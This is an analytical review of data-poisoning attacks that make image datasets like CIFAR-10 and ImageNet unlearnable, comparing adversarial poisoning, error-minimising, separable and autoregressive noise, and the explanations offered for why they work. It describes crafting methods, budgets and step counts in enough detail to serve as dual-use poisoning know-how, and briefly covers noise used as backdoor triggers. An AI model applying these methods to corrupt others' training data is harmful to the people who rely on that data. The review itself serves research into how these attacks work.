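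The workshop version also shows that the 6.25% comes from the untargeted objective, because it already reported this figure and that objective was its only method. On CIFAR-10, then, the poisoner can push accuracy below chance without choosing a target class.

A smaller budget makes the poison harder to see but also weaker. A budget of 4/255 lets each colour value change by up to four levels out of 255, and a budget of 8/255 by up to eight. The workshop paper illustrates this trade-off with a picture of a frog, shown unchanged and at both budgets. The accuracies above are all for the 8/255 budget.

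Researchers disagree about whether an attack that pushes accuracy below chance is better than one that pushes it to chance. Fowl and colleagues treat lower accuracy as a stronger attack. Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, score attacks on CIFAR-10 by how close the victim's accuracy comes to chance (10%), and note that the field has no common standard. There is a good argument for their choice if the aim is to make data worthless, because a network that guesses at random can't be repaired, but one that errs in a regular way might be. A user can correct a two-class network that is always wrong by swapping its two answers. The repair is harder with ten classes, but a network with regular errors has still learned to tell some of the classes apart, and a user with a few clean, labelled images could notice the pattern.

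### Comparison with earlier attacks

Fowl and colleagues compared their attack with four others, each of which deals with the two-level problem in its own way.

TensorClog tries to stop the victim model from learning by perturbing the images so that the training gradients become very small and the parameters hardly move. Models trained on adversarial poisons instead fit the poisoned images almost perfectly, so training looks normal to someone who watches only the training loss.

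Gradient alignment works on the direction of the gradients instead of their size. Geiping and colleagues developed it in 2020 for targeted poisoning, which aims at a single image. The poisoner writes down a loss $L_{adv}$ that is low when the network makes the desired mistake, and chooses perturbations that bring the cosine

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta L_{adv}\cdot\nabla_\theta L_{train}}{\|\nabla_\theta L_{adv}\|\,\|\nabla_\theta L_{train}\|}$$

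close to 1, where $L_{train}$ is the ordinary loss on the perturbed images. When the two gradients point the same way, each training step that lowers the victim's own loss also lowers the poisoner's. Fowl and colleagues adapted the method by replacing the mistake on one image with mistakes in general.

DeepConfuse trains a second network, an auto-encoder, to produce the perturbations. The auto-encoder takes in an image and outputs an array of the same size. Fowl reports that DeepConfuse takes five to seven GPU-days on simple datasets. By comparison, six hours on four GPUs is one GPU-day.

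The last of the four is error-minimising noise, which *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a few months earlier. This method uses PGD to lower the loss on the correct label instead of raising it.

| Training data for a ResNet-18 | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment | 53.67% |
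| DeepConfuse | 31.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 19.85% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 6.25% |

An attack designed for test time ranks ahead of four designed for, or adapted to, training data. Such comparisons depend on how carefully researchers run the competing methods. The figure for error-minimising noise looks fair, since Huang and colleagues report 19.93% for their own method on the same architecture. The figure for gradient alignment is less settled, because Fowl and colleagues gave it as 36.83% in the workshop version, almost 17 points lower than in the later paper. Gradient alignment ranks third among the competitors with either figure, and adversarial poisoning still leads, but the difference shows how much a baseline's result can depend on its settings.

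### ImageNet

The ImageNet experiments test whether the attack depends on small images and few classes. A network trained on clean ImageNet reached 66.56% accuracy. Untargeted poisoning reduced this to 36.63%, and class-targeted poisoning reduced it to 1.45%.

Even with the class-targeted poison, the network's 1.45% accuracy is above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. But on the 50,000 validation images that researchers commonly use for such tests, that is only 725 correct answers, while the clean network would give about 33,000. The untargeted attack, which had pushed CIFAR-10 networks below chance, left an ImageNet network with more than half of its usual accuracy.

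Fowl and colleagues suspect that the untargeted attack pushes its images into a few of the 1,000 classes. It takes whatever wrong class raises the loss most easily, and some classes may be easy to reach from almost any image. This would weaken the poison. Suppose the attack pushes the images of all 1,000 classes into just 50. On average, pictures with 20 different labels then contain patterns of the same class. A victim that learns only these patterns can narrow the label down to 20 candidates but can't choose among them. To lower its training loss further, it has to learn from the visible content of the pictures, which the poisoner wants to prevent. A permutation avoids this problem because each target class belongs to only one label, so the patterns suffice to predict the label in the training data.

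The comparison is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the two attacks also differ in another way. A class-targeted attack perturbs all pictures of one class toward the same target class, whereas an untargeted attack can perturb two pictures of the same dog breed toward different classes. Either difference would make class-targeted perturbations predict the label more reliably, and the ImageNet results don't show which accounts for more of the 35-point gap.

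Fowl and colleagues released their poisoned version of ImageNet, called ImageNet-P, so that others could study the attack. The class-targeted version of the attack, known as Targeted Adversarial Poisoning, has since become a common baseline. Liu and colleagues still include it among theirs in 2026.

### Weaker attacks and other crafting networks

An attack that works well at test time doesn't always make strong poison. Fowl and colleagues tried several on CIFAR-10, with the same budget of 8/255. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one large step, left the victim with 76.35% accuracy. An attack based on the work of Carlini and Wagner (2017) left it with 48.40%. This attack works on the raw class scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, and raises the second-highest score until it exceeds the highest. The workshop paper adds an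 attack that doesn't use the classes and instead makes the values in the network's feature layer as large as possible. PGD on the cross-entropy loss gave the strongest poison.

The poison was stronger when PGD ran for more steps. The victim's accuracy was 16.53% with 50 steps, 9.87% with 100 and 6.25% with 250. Fifty steps at the larger budget should already fool the crafting model on nearly every image, since the much smaller perturbations of Ilyas and colleagues were enough to fool an ordinary CIFAR-10 network completely. So the improvement can't come from fooling the crafting model on many more images.

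A more likely reason is that the cross-entropy loss keeps rising after the model's prediction has become wrong. When the probability of the correct class falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the prediction stays wrong, but the loss rises from 4.6 to 9.2. Later steps can therefore keep strengthening the patterns that lower the probability of the correct class, long after a test-time attacker would have stopped. These stronger patterns give the victim model more to learn from. This explanation is inferred from the form of the loss, and the ablation shows only that accuracy falls as the number of steps increases.

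The choice of crafting network mattered less. According to the workshop paper, many combinations of attack, crafting architecture and settings produced effective poison. This helps a poisoner who can't know which network the victim will train, and it is consistent with the small differences in results across the five victim architectures.

### Why twenty steps seemed not to work

Five months before Fowl and colleagues published their paper, Huang and colleagues tested error-maximising noise as poison and concluded that it didn't work. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images was robust to the noise and still learned to classify clean images. Huang and colleagues called error-minimising noise the only effective kind when each image gets its own perturbation. Yet the two papers' experiments look almost the same. Each used CIFAR-10, a trained ResNet-18 as the crafting model, a budget of 8/255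 and perturbations on the whole training set.

The obvious difference is that Huang and colleagues ran PGD for 20 steps and Fowl and colleagues ran it for 250. Liu and colleagues attribute the disagreement to this difference in their 2026 paper, where 20-step examples fail as poison and 250-step examples succeed. The ablation partly supports their explanation, since accuracy falls as the number of steps grows.

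The number of steps probably doesn't explain the whole contradiction, though. The ablation starts at 50 steps, where the poison already cut accuracy to 16.53%, lower than any of the four competing attacks did. A single step of FGSM left accuracy at 76.35%. If the poison gets steadily stronger with more steps, 20 steps should give an accuracy between these two. That is at least 18 percentage points below the clean accuracy, so the network would hardly be robust. For steps alone to explain the contradiction, 20 small steps would have to make weaker poison than one large step.

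The shorter attack also had enough steps to use the full budget. Huang and colleagues give their step size as a tenth of the budget, at least for error-minimising noise. If they used the same size for error-maximising noise, ten steps in one direction would move a colour value from its original level to the limit, and 20 steps would move it from one limit to the other. A longer attack adds the chance to revise which values go up and which go down.

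The crafting procedures also differ in their use of augmentation. Huang and colleagues describe making their noise by running the standard 20-step attack on the stored images, but their victim models trained on randomly shifted, cropped, flipped and rotated copies. Fowl and colleagues included similar random changes in the attack, and Fowl names this as one reason loss maximisation succeeded. Augmentation is a plausible second cause, but it doesn't defeat small perturbations in general, because the error-minimising noise of Huang and colleagues survived the same shifts and flips. Comparing 20-step attacks with and without augmentation would show how much the augmentation and the number of steps each contribute.

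Other results from Huang and colleagues had already suggested that error-maximising noise can do damage. Besides giving each image its own perturbation, they computed one for each class and added it to every image in that class. Unlike the per-image noise, this shared noise did hurt learning. Clean test accuracy never rose above about 50%, and after roughly the fifteenth of 60 passes over the data the network learned little that was useful. Huang and colleagues explained the difference by arguing that a perturbation shared by a whole class has an obvious connection with the label, while they saw no such connection when every image has its own. They also expected images with a high loss to contribute more to learning than images with a low loss, which would make error-maximising noise the wrong choice of poison.

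They then used the class perturbations as backdoor triggers. They trained networks with the noise on part of the training set, added another class's perturbation to clean test images, and counted how often the networks classified them as that class. Error-maximising noise succeeded more than 75% of the time when only 20% of the training images carried it. Random and error-minimising noise had to be on at least 80% of the images to do about as well. Huang and colleagues suggest that a network pays more attention to hard images, and so memorises more of their noise. In that case, a high loss helps the network learn the perturbation as well as the picture, and raising the loss would not necessarily weaken the poison.

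The measurement by Huang and colleagues may well be correct for the attack they ran, but later results contradict their general conclusion that error-maximising noise can't make images unlearnable when each image has its own perturbation. When the attack used at least 50 steps and included augmentation, error-maximising noise did more damage on CIFAR-10 than their error-minimising noise.

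## What the poisoned network learned

A network that gets only 6.25% of clean test images right may have failed to fit its training data, or it may have fitted the data well but learned something that gives wrong answers on clean images. Fowl and colleagues ran several experiments to find out which had happened and what the network had learned.

### The training images with and without perturbations

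The victim network, a ResNet-18, correctly classified 99.99% of the 50,000 poisoned training images. When Fowl and colleagues tested it on the original, unperturbed versions of the same images, its accuracy was 6.16%.

These two figures rule out the possibility that the poison works by blocking training, as TensorClog tries to do. They also count against ordinary overfitting. An overfitted network has memorised details of its training pictures, so it recognises them better than new ones. This network did no better on the unperturbed originals of its training pictures than on test images, so if it memorised anything, it memorised the perturbations.

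Removing the perturbation is therefore a small change that turns a correct answer into a wrong one. In their workshop paper, Fowl and colleagues describe this as a duality in which the clean training images are adversarial examples for a network trained on the perturbed ones. Nobody attacked that network to find these examples. Four other architectures behaved similarly, with at least 99.94% accuracy on the poisoned images and between 6.15% and 10.98% on the originals.

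### Random patterns that predict the label

The workshop paper's abstract suggests a simple explanation, that adversarial and clean images look so different to a network that learning from one kind is useless for classifying the other. The network trained on random noise reached 90.52% accuracy, so leaving the range of natural images isn't enough to cause this. But if each image gets its own random noise, that noise has no connection with the label, unlike adversarial perturbations, and the network gains nothing by learning it.

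Random noise can be very harmful when it predicts the label. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) tested a poison that adds one fixed random pattern per class to every CIFAR-10 image of that class. A network trained on this data classified 100% of held-out poisoned images correctly, but only 10.46% of clean ones. So a perturbation can ruin a network without coming from an attack on a trained model, as long as it predicts the label well enough for the network to rely on it.

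Clean images contain none of these random patterns, so a network that relies on them scores close to the 10% expected from guessing. Zhu and colleagues also report clean accuracies for four other poisons, and none is below 10%. Adversarial poisoning lowers clean accuracy to 6.25%, so the network's errors must be more regular than guesses.

### Cats pushed towards frogs

Fowl and colleagues looked for such a regularity with a class-targeted attack. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes from 0 to 9, and the attack pushed class $i$ towards class $i+3$, starting again from 0 after 9. Cats are class 3 and frogs are class 6, so every picture of a cat kept the label "cat" but received a perturbation that made the crafting model classify it as a frog.

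The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues lead to a specific prediction here. If the perturbation contains patterns that normally accompany frogs, the victim will learn that those patterns mean "cat". A clean picture of a frog contains the same patterns naturally, so the victim should call it a cat. The same reasoning applies to every other class:

| Training image and label | Class it is pushed towards | Predicted error on clean images |
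|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Cat | Cats called airplanes |
| Cat | Frog | Frogs called cats |
| Frog | Truck | Trucks called frogs |
| Truck | Bird | Birds called trucks |
| Bird | Dog | Dogs called birds |

The victim's errors on clean test images followed the pattern of the attack in reverse. The crafting model classified perturbed cats as frogs, and the victim classified clean frogs as cats. This is difficult to explain if the perturbations are meaningless to a new network, because they are the only thing in the victim's training data that links cats with frogs.

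Training accuracy can't show whether the network relies on the visible shape or the faint pattern, because the two always agree on the poisoned images. Suppose a network gives 1 point to the label that goes with the shape and 3 points to the label that goes with the pattern. For a poisoned cat, the cat shape and the frog pattern both indicate "cat", which gets all 4 points. For a clean frog, the frog shape gives 1 point to "frog", but the frog pattern gives 3 points to "cat", so the network answers "cat". A network with the weights reversed would also give all 4 points to "cat" in training, but it would classify the clean frog correctly.

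### Why accuracy falls below chance

This is why the victim's accuracy falls below chance. A clean image of a frog contains a cue that the victim has learned to associate with one particular wrong class, so it tends to pick that class rather than one at random. The more it relies on this cue, the closer its accuracy comes to zero.

The 6.25% result came from an untargeted attack, which has no fixed map from one class to another. The reasoning still works, because the attack always moves an image away from its own class. Let $Q(t\mid y)$ be the share of training images of class $y$ that the crafting model assigns to class $t$ after the attack. CIFAR-10's classes are equally large, so among all the training images that carry the pattern of class $t$, the share labelled $y$ is

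$$P(y\mid t)=\frac{Q(t\mid y)}{\sum_{y'}Q(t\mid y')}$$

For example, suppose the attack turns 60% of cats, 20% of horses and 10% of deer into "dogs", and no images of any other class. Of the training images with the dog pattern, 67% are labeled "cat", 22% "horse" and 11% "deer". None is labeled "dog", because the crafting model never classifies a successfully attacked dog as a dog. A victim that relied only on these patterns would label a clean dog "cat", rank "dog" among the least likely labels, and have an accuracy of 0%.

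The actual accuracy is a little higher, so the victim doesn't follow the misleading pattern on every clean image. Suppose it recognises 5% of clean images from their visible content, follows the pattern on a share $s$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is then $0.05 + 0.1\,(0.95 - s)$, and an accuracy of 6.25% requires $s = 0.825$. If it recognises none, $s$ is only 0.375. So the accuracy alone doesn't show how often the victim follows the pattern. The confusion pattern is better evidence because it shows which wrong answers the victim gives.

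### Correcting the labels

If the poisoned images contain useful patterns with the wrong labels, changing the labels should turn the poison into usable training data. Fowl and colleagues tried this with the images that had produced the 6.25% result. They left the pixels unchanged and replaced each original label with the class that the crafting model assigned to the perturbed image. For example, a dog image that the crafting model classified as a cat was now labeled "cat".

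A ResNet-18 trained on the relabelled images reached 78.98% accuracy on clean test images, even though nearly every label in its training set looks wrong to a person. Training on the set whose labels all look right gave 6.25% accuracy.

They also tried soft labels, which give the crafting model's probability for every class instead of its single best answer. Soft labels gave 75.69% accuracy, which was worse than hard labels, and they were also worse for three of the other four architectures, even though they contain more information. The paper does not explain why. The difference matters little for the main result, since accuracy was at least 69% with either kind of label on all five architectures.

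Relabelling may also work for another reason. The new labels come from a trained CIFAR-10 classifier, and a network can learn a lot by copying another network's predictions, even on unrelated images, because the predictions reveal where the first network's class boundaries lie. In that case, the perturbations wouldn't need to contain any useful features. Wallace (2019) raises a similar concern, interpreting training on the relabelled datasets as learning from another model's errors.

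To test this, Fowl and colleagues took photographs of house numbers from the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset. They labelled each photograph with the CIFAR-10 class that the crafting model assigned to it, so a picture of a 7 might be labelled "ship". They then trained new networks on these pairs and tested them on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Victim architecture | Poison, original labels | Poison, hard labels from crafting model | House numbers, hard labels from crafting model |
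|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 6.25% | 78.98% | 30.19% |
| VGG19 | 10.98% | 74.95% | 31.13% |
| GoogLeNet | 7.03% | 77.72% | 40.71% |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.16% | 78.55% | 40.31% |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.11% | 74.33% | 34.18% |

The control shows that the crafting model's labels are not enough on their own, but they may still contribute. A ResNet-18 that has only seen house numbers should get 10% on animals and vehicles, but it got 30.19%. That gain of about 20 points is 29% of the gain from the relabelled poison. For GoogLeNet, the share is 45%.

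The test with house numbers may also understate how much a network can learn by copying. House numbers look very different from CIFAR-10 images, so the crafting model's labels for them may reveal little about how it separates cats from dogs. A closer control would use photographs of animals and vehicles from another source. The confusion pattern avoids this weakness because the victim in that experiment never received any of the crafting model's labels.

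### Recognising cats without seeing one

In another experiment, Fowl and colleagues trained a network without any pictures of cats, and it still recognised clean images of cats. It also classified clean images of frogs as trucks.

Both results make sense if the attack shifts classes by three and each image takes the label of its target class. Perturbed airplanes then have both the patterns and the label for "cat", so a network can learn to recognise cats from them. Cats are the only images that the attack pushes towards "frog", so if they are left out, no training image has that label and nothing trains the network to answer "frog".

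The network classified the clean frogs as "truck". In the training set, the attack had pushed pictures of frogs towards "truck", and the relabelling had given them that label. The network seems to have learned the visible shape of a frog as a sign of a truck, and to have used it when it had no label for the frog pattern. This would mean that the network also learns the visible cue, even from training data where the faint cue usually decides the answer.

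### Poison made from a robust network

Fowl and colleagues used an ordinary model to craft the adversarial poisons described so far. An adversarially trained model relies mainly on robust features. If the poisons work through non-robust features, perturbations made against an adversarially trained model should do much less damage.

The results supported this. A victim trained on perturbations from an adversarially trained crafting model reached 81.79% accuracy on clean images, compared with 6.25% when the crafting model was an ordinary one. The perturbations from the adversarially trained model still did some harm, since accuracy was about 13 points lower than after clean training and about 9 points lower than with random noise.

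The likely reason is that a cat's outline remains recognizable after a small perturbation, and the image is still labeled "cat". The victim therefore learns to associate the outline with the correct label, which helps it classify clean images.

This comparison changes two things at once, though. An adversarially trained network is harder to fool, and it may still assign many of the perturbed images to their original class. The attack could fail as poison because its perturbations contain the wrong kind of feature, or just because they contain too little of any feature. These explanations are hard to separate because a robust feature is by definition one that a small perturbation can't reverse.

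### The same images with two sets of labels

The relabelled datasets that Ilyas and colleagues made in 2019 contain nearly the same kind of image as the poisons that Fowl and colleagues made in 2021. The main difference is that the 2019 labels match the perturbation, while the 2021 labels match the visible picture.

Setting the ordinary and robust crafting models side by side makes the relationship clearer:

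| Crafting model | Accuracy with original labels | Accuracy with target-class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.25% (Fowl and colleagues) | 43.7% (Ilyas and colleagues, fixed targets) |
| Adversarially trained | 81.79% (Fowl and colleagues) | 5.8% (Ilyas and colleagues, fixed targets) |

With an ordinary crafting model, the victim learns from the faint pattern, which matches the target-class label. Training on target-class labels therefore gives a useful classifier, and training on the original labels, which match the visible picture, gives a bad one. With a robust crafting model, the perturbation contains little that the victim can use, so the victim learns from the visible picture instead. It then learns the task from images that keep their original labels, and learns to mislabel objects from images with target-class labels.

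The numbers in the table come from different experiments, so they aren't directly comparable. Fowl and colleagues allowed larger perturbations, which may be one reason their relabelled poisons gave 78.98% rather than 43.7%. Their relabelling experiment is a tighter comparison of the two labellings because it kept the images the same. Relabelling them raised the accuracy from 6.25% to 78.98%.

### Which cue wins

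A clean image contains both kinds of cue, and after poisoning they lead to different answers. The network associates a clean frog's shape with "frog" but its faint natural patterns with "cat". Its accuracy of 6.25% means that it seldom classifies by shape. The 2019 networks with fixed targets also had conflicting cues, but relied on the faint patterns less consistently.

Experiments on other poisons make the conflict even more explicit by adding the poison's patterns to test images. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) tested four poisons that change all the images of a class in the same way. The networks classified 86% to 100% of test images correctly when each image carried the pattern of its own class, but only 0% to 6.4% when it carried the pattern of the next class. With the pattern of a randomly chosen class, accuracy was 10.4% to 14.9%. A network that used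 only the pattern would score about 10%, since a random pattern matches the image's class one time in ten. These patterns are artificial and follow a single rule within each class, so they may be easier to learn than adversarial perturbations. Still, the results show that a network can almost completely ignore a clearly visible object.

Unlike other poisons, adversarial poison teaches a network useful patterns. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) tested this in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* They took a ResNet-18 trained on the class-targeted poison and replaced its last layer, which turns features into class scores. They trained the new layer on 5,000 clean images and kept all the other layers fixed. The network's accuracy on clean test images rose to 69.99%. The same procedure gave 35.97% for a network with random parameters and 39.56% for one trained on error-minimising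 noise with a separate perturbation for each image.

They repeated the test with copies of the network saved throughout training. While the poisoned network's own accuracy dropped below chance, the accuracy with a new last layer kept improving, so the features were becoming more useful for classifying clean images. With the fixed random patterns described earlier, features from early in training also gave good results (66.79% at best), but further training made them worse. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute the difference to the content of the perturbations. Error-maximising noise contains features that models use to classify images, so a network trained on it keeps learning features that also help with clean images.

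This result is consistent with a network that has learned useful patterns and attached them to the wrong labels. However, training the last layer on 5,000 clean images can do more than rename the ten classes. It can also give new weight to features that the poisoned network hardly used, including visible ones. A stricter test would leave the network unchanged and only rename its answers according to the attack's map, so that "cat" becomes "frog" and "airplane" becomes "cat". High accuracy after renaming would mean that the network had learned the right classes under the wrong names.

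### What the feature account leaves open

The feature account explains which wrong classes the victim network predicts better than it explains why the network learns the faint perturbations instead of the visible shapes. In the poisoned training set, the shapes predict the labels just as well, and they are the cue a person would use. One proposed explanation is that the perturbations are shortcuts, cues so easy to learn that the network learns little else.

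Much of the damage comes later in training, which complicates that answer. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, trained networks for 100 epochs, or passes over the data, and recorded the best clean accuracy each reached. A leading error-maximising poison was seven times less effective if training stopped at epoch 8. The network therefore first learns something that works on clean images, and only later depends on cues that mislead it. Across the poisons they tested, those that let the training loss fall faster also led to lower peak clean accuracy, so ease of learning does seem to matter.

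In the same experiments, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that stronger, more transferable attacks did not make stronger poisons. This result is harder to reconcile with the feature account. If a perturbation works as poison because it contains patterns that many networks use, one that fools many networks should make especially strong poison. One possible reason for the result is that a test-time attack succeeds if each image ends up in any wrong class, while a poison also needs its added patterns to match the labels in a regular way. An attack could become better at fooling networks without making that match more regular.

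## Noise that lowers the loss, and the shortcut explanation

Training on images with error-minimising noise, which lowers the loss on the correct label, cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images to 19.93%. An explanation based only on features of the wrong class doesn't cover this result. It can explain why a network trained on pictures of cats that carry frog patterns learns to call frogs cats. By the same reasoning, though, error-minimising noise should be harmless, because it should turn a picture of a cat into a clearer example of a cat.

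### How error-minimising noise is made

Huang and colleagues started from the way images influence training. With the cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score of the correct class is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives that class. At a probability of 0.6 the gradient is −0.4, and at 0.99 it is −0.01, forty times weaker. An image that the network already classifies with near certainty hardly changes the parameters. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for noise that brings every image close to this state:

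$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

The noise and the network's parameters both lower the same loss. For CIFAR-10, with separate noise for each image, the procedure alternates between them:

1. Start with an untrained ResNet-18.
2. Train it on ten batches of images with their current noise.
3. For every training image, run 20 steps of PGD that subtract the sign of the gradient instead of adding it.
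4. Stop if the network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The training in step 2 has to be short, because a network that trained for longer would presumably reach a low error by learning the pictures themselves, leaving little error for the noise to reduce.

In the per-class version, all images of a class share one perturbation. The procedure goes through a fifth of the training images and adds one small step for each, so the noise doesn't adapt to any particular image. This takes about 10% as long as an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for the per-image version.

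| Dataset (ResNet-18 victim) | Classes | Accuracy with per-image noise | Accuracy with per-class noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 19.93% (clean: 94.77%) | 16.42% (clean: 94.95%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 14.81% (clean: 70.96%) | 3.95% (clean: 70.50%) |
| ImageNet subset | 100 | 12.20% (clean: 60.42%) | 2.70% (clean: 76.52%) |

The clean figures for the ImageNet subset differ because the per-image experiment used only a fifth of the training images.

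Per-class noise computed on one dataset can also poison another. Huang and colleagues computed the noise on ImageNet, matched each CIFAR-10 class with a similar ImageNet class (dogs with golden retrievers, frogs with tailed frogs), and added the noise to CIFAR-10. Three architectures trained on the result reached only around 10% accuracy.

These results are solid, but the argument that the noise leaves nothing to learn can't fully explain them. The noise lowers the crafting network's loss, but a victim network starts from random parameters, so with ten classes its loss starts near $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.3, whatever noise the images carry. To lower that loss, the victim has to learn something, and since it then fails on clean images, it must have learned mostly the noise.

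Huang and colleagues seem to hold both views. In their problem statement, they describe the goal as a strong correlation between noise and labels, even though they saw no such correlation in per-image noise.

### A linear classifier that sees only the noise

To check whether the noise predicts the label, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, subtracted the clean images from the poisoned ones, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained simple classifiers on the perturbations alone. They tested noise that raises the loss, noise that lowers it, DeepConfuse, and Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA), a method that approximates the two-level problem with a simplified mathematical model of how networks train.

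| What the classifier trains on | Linear classifier | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean CIFAR-10 images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| NTGA perturbations | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted | 100.0% | 100.0% |

These accuracies are measured on the training data, but memorisation can't explain a perfect fit, because a linear classifier with 3,072 inputs can fit arbitrary labels on only a few thousand examples, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000. Perturbations of the same class must therefore share patterns that predict the label, even though the poisoner computed each one separately.

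Networks with the common ReLU activation function are piecewise linear in their inputs, and all the attacks had used such networks to craft their perturbations. To test whether this caused the separability, Yu and colleagues crafted new perturbations with a smooth activation function (tanh). A linear classifier still fitted 92.7% of the untargeted adversarial perturbations and 100% of the other two kinds they tried.

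They concluded that all these attacks work by creating shortcuts. On this account, it matters little whether the noise raises or lowers the loss, because either way each class ends up with its own simple pattern, and the victim network learns the patterns instead of what the pictures show. A familiar natural example is a network that recognises cows by the grass around them and fails when the grass is missing. In a poisoned dataset, the noise plays the role of the grass, but it covers the whole picture and is too faint for a person to see.

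### Separable noise made without a network

Effective poisons have linearly separable perturbations, but so far this is a correlation. The separability could be a side effect of whatever makes the poisons effective. Yu and colleagues therefore made linearly separable noise directly, without a crafting model or gradients.

For a 32 × 32 image, their algorithm works with 25 numbers, one for each patch in a 5 × 5 grid. It assigns each class a different corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube and draws a random point around that corner for each training image. The coordinates of these points are correlated in a random way that differs between classes, but a flat boundary still separates any two classes if the cube is large enough. The algorithm then expands each number into a patch of 8 × 8 pixels and crops the resulting 40 × 40 pattern to 32 × 32. It scales the pattern down to an $L_2$ norm of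 at most 1.30, about three quarters of the norm of a perturbation that changes every colour value by 8/255.

A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise classified only 13.54% of clean test images correctly. Accuracy was 10.6% for a DenseNet-121 and 28.3% for a VGG-11. On the first 100 classes of ImageNet, the noise reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%. The noise took less than three seconds to make on a single processor core, while Yu and colleagues needed about 3,500 seconds on one GPU to make error-minimising noise and 4,100 to make adversarial examples.

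These coloured patches contain nothing from frogs, trucks or any other natural object, so a poison doesn't need natural features of another class. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues later got a weaker but still seriously damaging result with the published version of the noise. Their ResNet-18 scored 25.75%, close to the 24.56% they measured for per-image error-minimising noise.

Yu and colleagues also claim that linear separability is sufficient for a successful attack, but one of their own ablations contradicts this. When they generated a separate number for every pixel instead of every 8 × 8 patch, the noise was just as separable, but networks trained with ordinary random crops and flips kept a high clean accuracy. This is probably because a shift of a pixel or two hardly changes an 8 × 8 patch but scrambles a pattern that varies from pixel to pixel. Fine-grained noise can still poison the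 data if every image of a class gets exactly the same pattern. When the pattern also varies from image to image, linear separability isn't enough, and a convolutional network must also be able to find the noise under augmentation.

### Autoregressive noise

Separability isn't necessary either. The counterexample comes from *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, whose noise also needs no crafting model. In an autoregressive process, each new value is a fixed weighted sum of the values before it. Take the rule

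$$x_t = 1.5\,x_{t-1} - 0.5\,x_{t-2}$$

Starting from 2 and 4, the rule gives 5, 5.5 and 5.75. Starting from 6 and 2, it gives 0, −1 and −1.5. A filter with the weights (−0.5, 1.5, −1) detects the rule in both sequences, even though they look unrelated. On the first sequence, the filter's first response is −0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × 4 − 5 = 0, and every later response is also 0. Sequences made with another rule generally give other values.

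The image version uses a 3 × 3 window. The first two rows and columns start as random numbers, and the ninth value in each window is a weighted sum of the other eight. The window moves across the image until every position is filled. The algorithm then discards the random border and scales the noise to an $L_2$ norm of 1. Each class has its own weights, with one set for each colour channel. Each image gets its own random starting values, so no two images of a class have the same noise.

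Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the linear test on this noise, and the classifier fitted only 39.58% of it, compared with 53.88% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The noise is therefore harder to separate linearly than the clean images.

A linear classifier fails on this noise because the noise is symmetric. The random starts are as likely to be positive as negative, so within a class any noise pattern $\delta$ is as likely as its negative, $-\delta$. Negating the input negates every weighted sum in the classifier, so a class that wins on $\delta$ by having the highest sum has the lowest sum on $-\delta$ and loses. Only a class that the classifier's constant terms favour can win on both, so the classifier can get only about half the patterns right. A filter followed by a check for zero doesn't have this problem, because zero stays zero when negated. The paper that introduced the noise sets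 the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand and shows that the network classifies the noise perfectly.

Autoregressive noise is very effective as poison. The paper compares attacks at an $L_2$ budget of 1, which is tighter than the usual 8/255 per colour value and weakens adversarial poisoning. A ResNet-18 reached 11.75% accuracy after training on images with autoregressive noise, 16.84% with error-maximising noise and 26.94% with error-minimising noise. With half the budget, the figures were 14.28%, 25.04% and 48.07%. The same ten sets of weights also reduced accuracy to 11.65% on STL-10, another collection of photographs in ten classes.

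Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest replacing "linearly separable" with "simple", since a small convolutional network can separate the autoregressive noise but a linear classifier can't. This also fits the unpatched noise, which is linearly separable but hard for a convolutional network to pick up once crops and flips move it around. However, "simple" has no exact definition, so anyone could call a pattern simple after seeing that it works.

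### Removing the linear cue

If a poison works through a linear shortcut, removing that shortcut should undo the damage. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images, which gave them one pattern of 3,072 weights per class. They then removed from every image whatever lay along those ten patterns:

$$x_r = (I - QQ^{\top})\,x$$

The ten columns of $Q$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the ten weight patterns. A new network trained on the images $x_r$ can't use any cue that lies along these vectors. On clean data, the operation lowers accuracy by about four points, from 94.37% to 90.16%.

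The table lists these results alongside those from the linear test on the noise alone and from the earlier experiment, which trains only a new last layer on clean images. A network with random parameters scores 35.97% in that experiment. All results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Poison | Linear fit to the noise | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy after removal | Best accuracy with a new last layer |
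|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, one pattern per class | 100% | 10.03% | 90.37% | 66.79% |
| Synthetic separable noise of Yu and colleagues | 100% | 25.75% | 87.99% | 43.31% |
| Error-minimising noise, per image | 100% | 24.56% | 65.17% | 39.56% |
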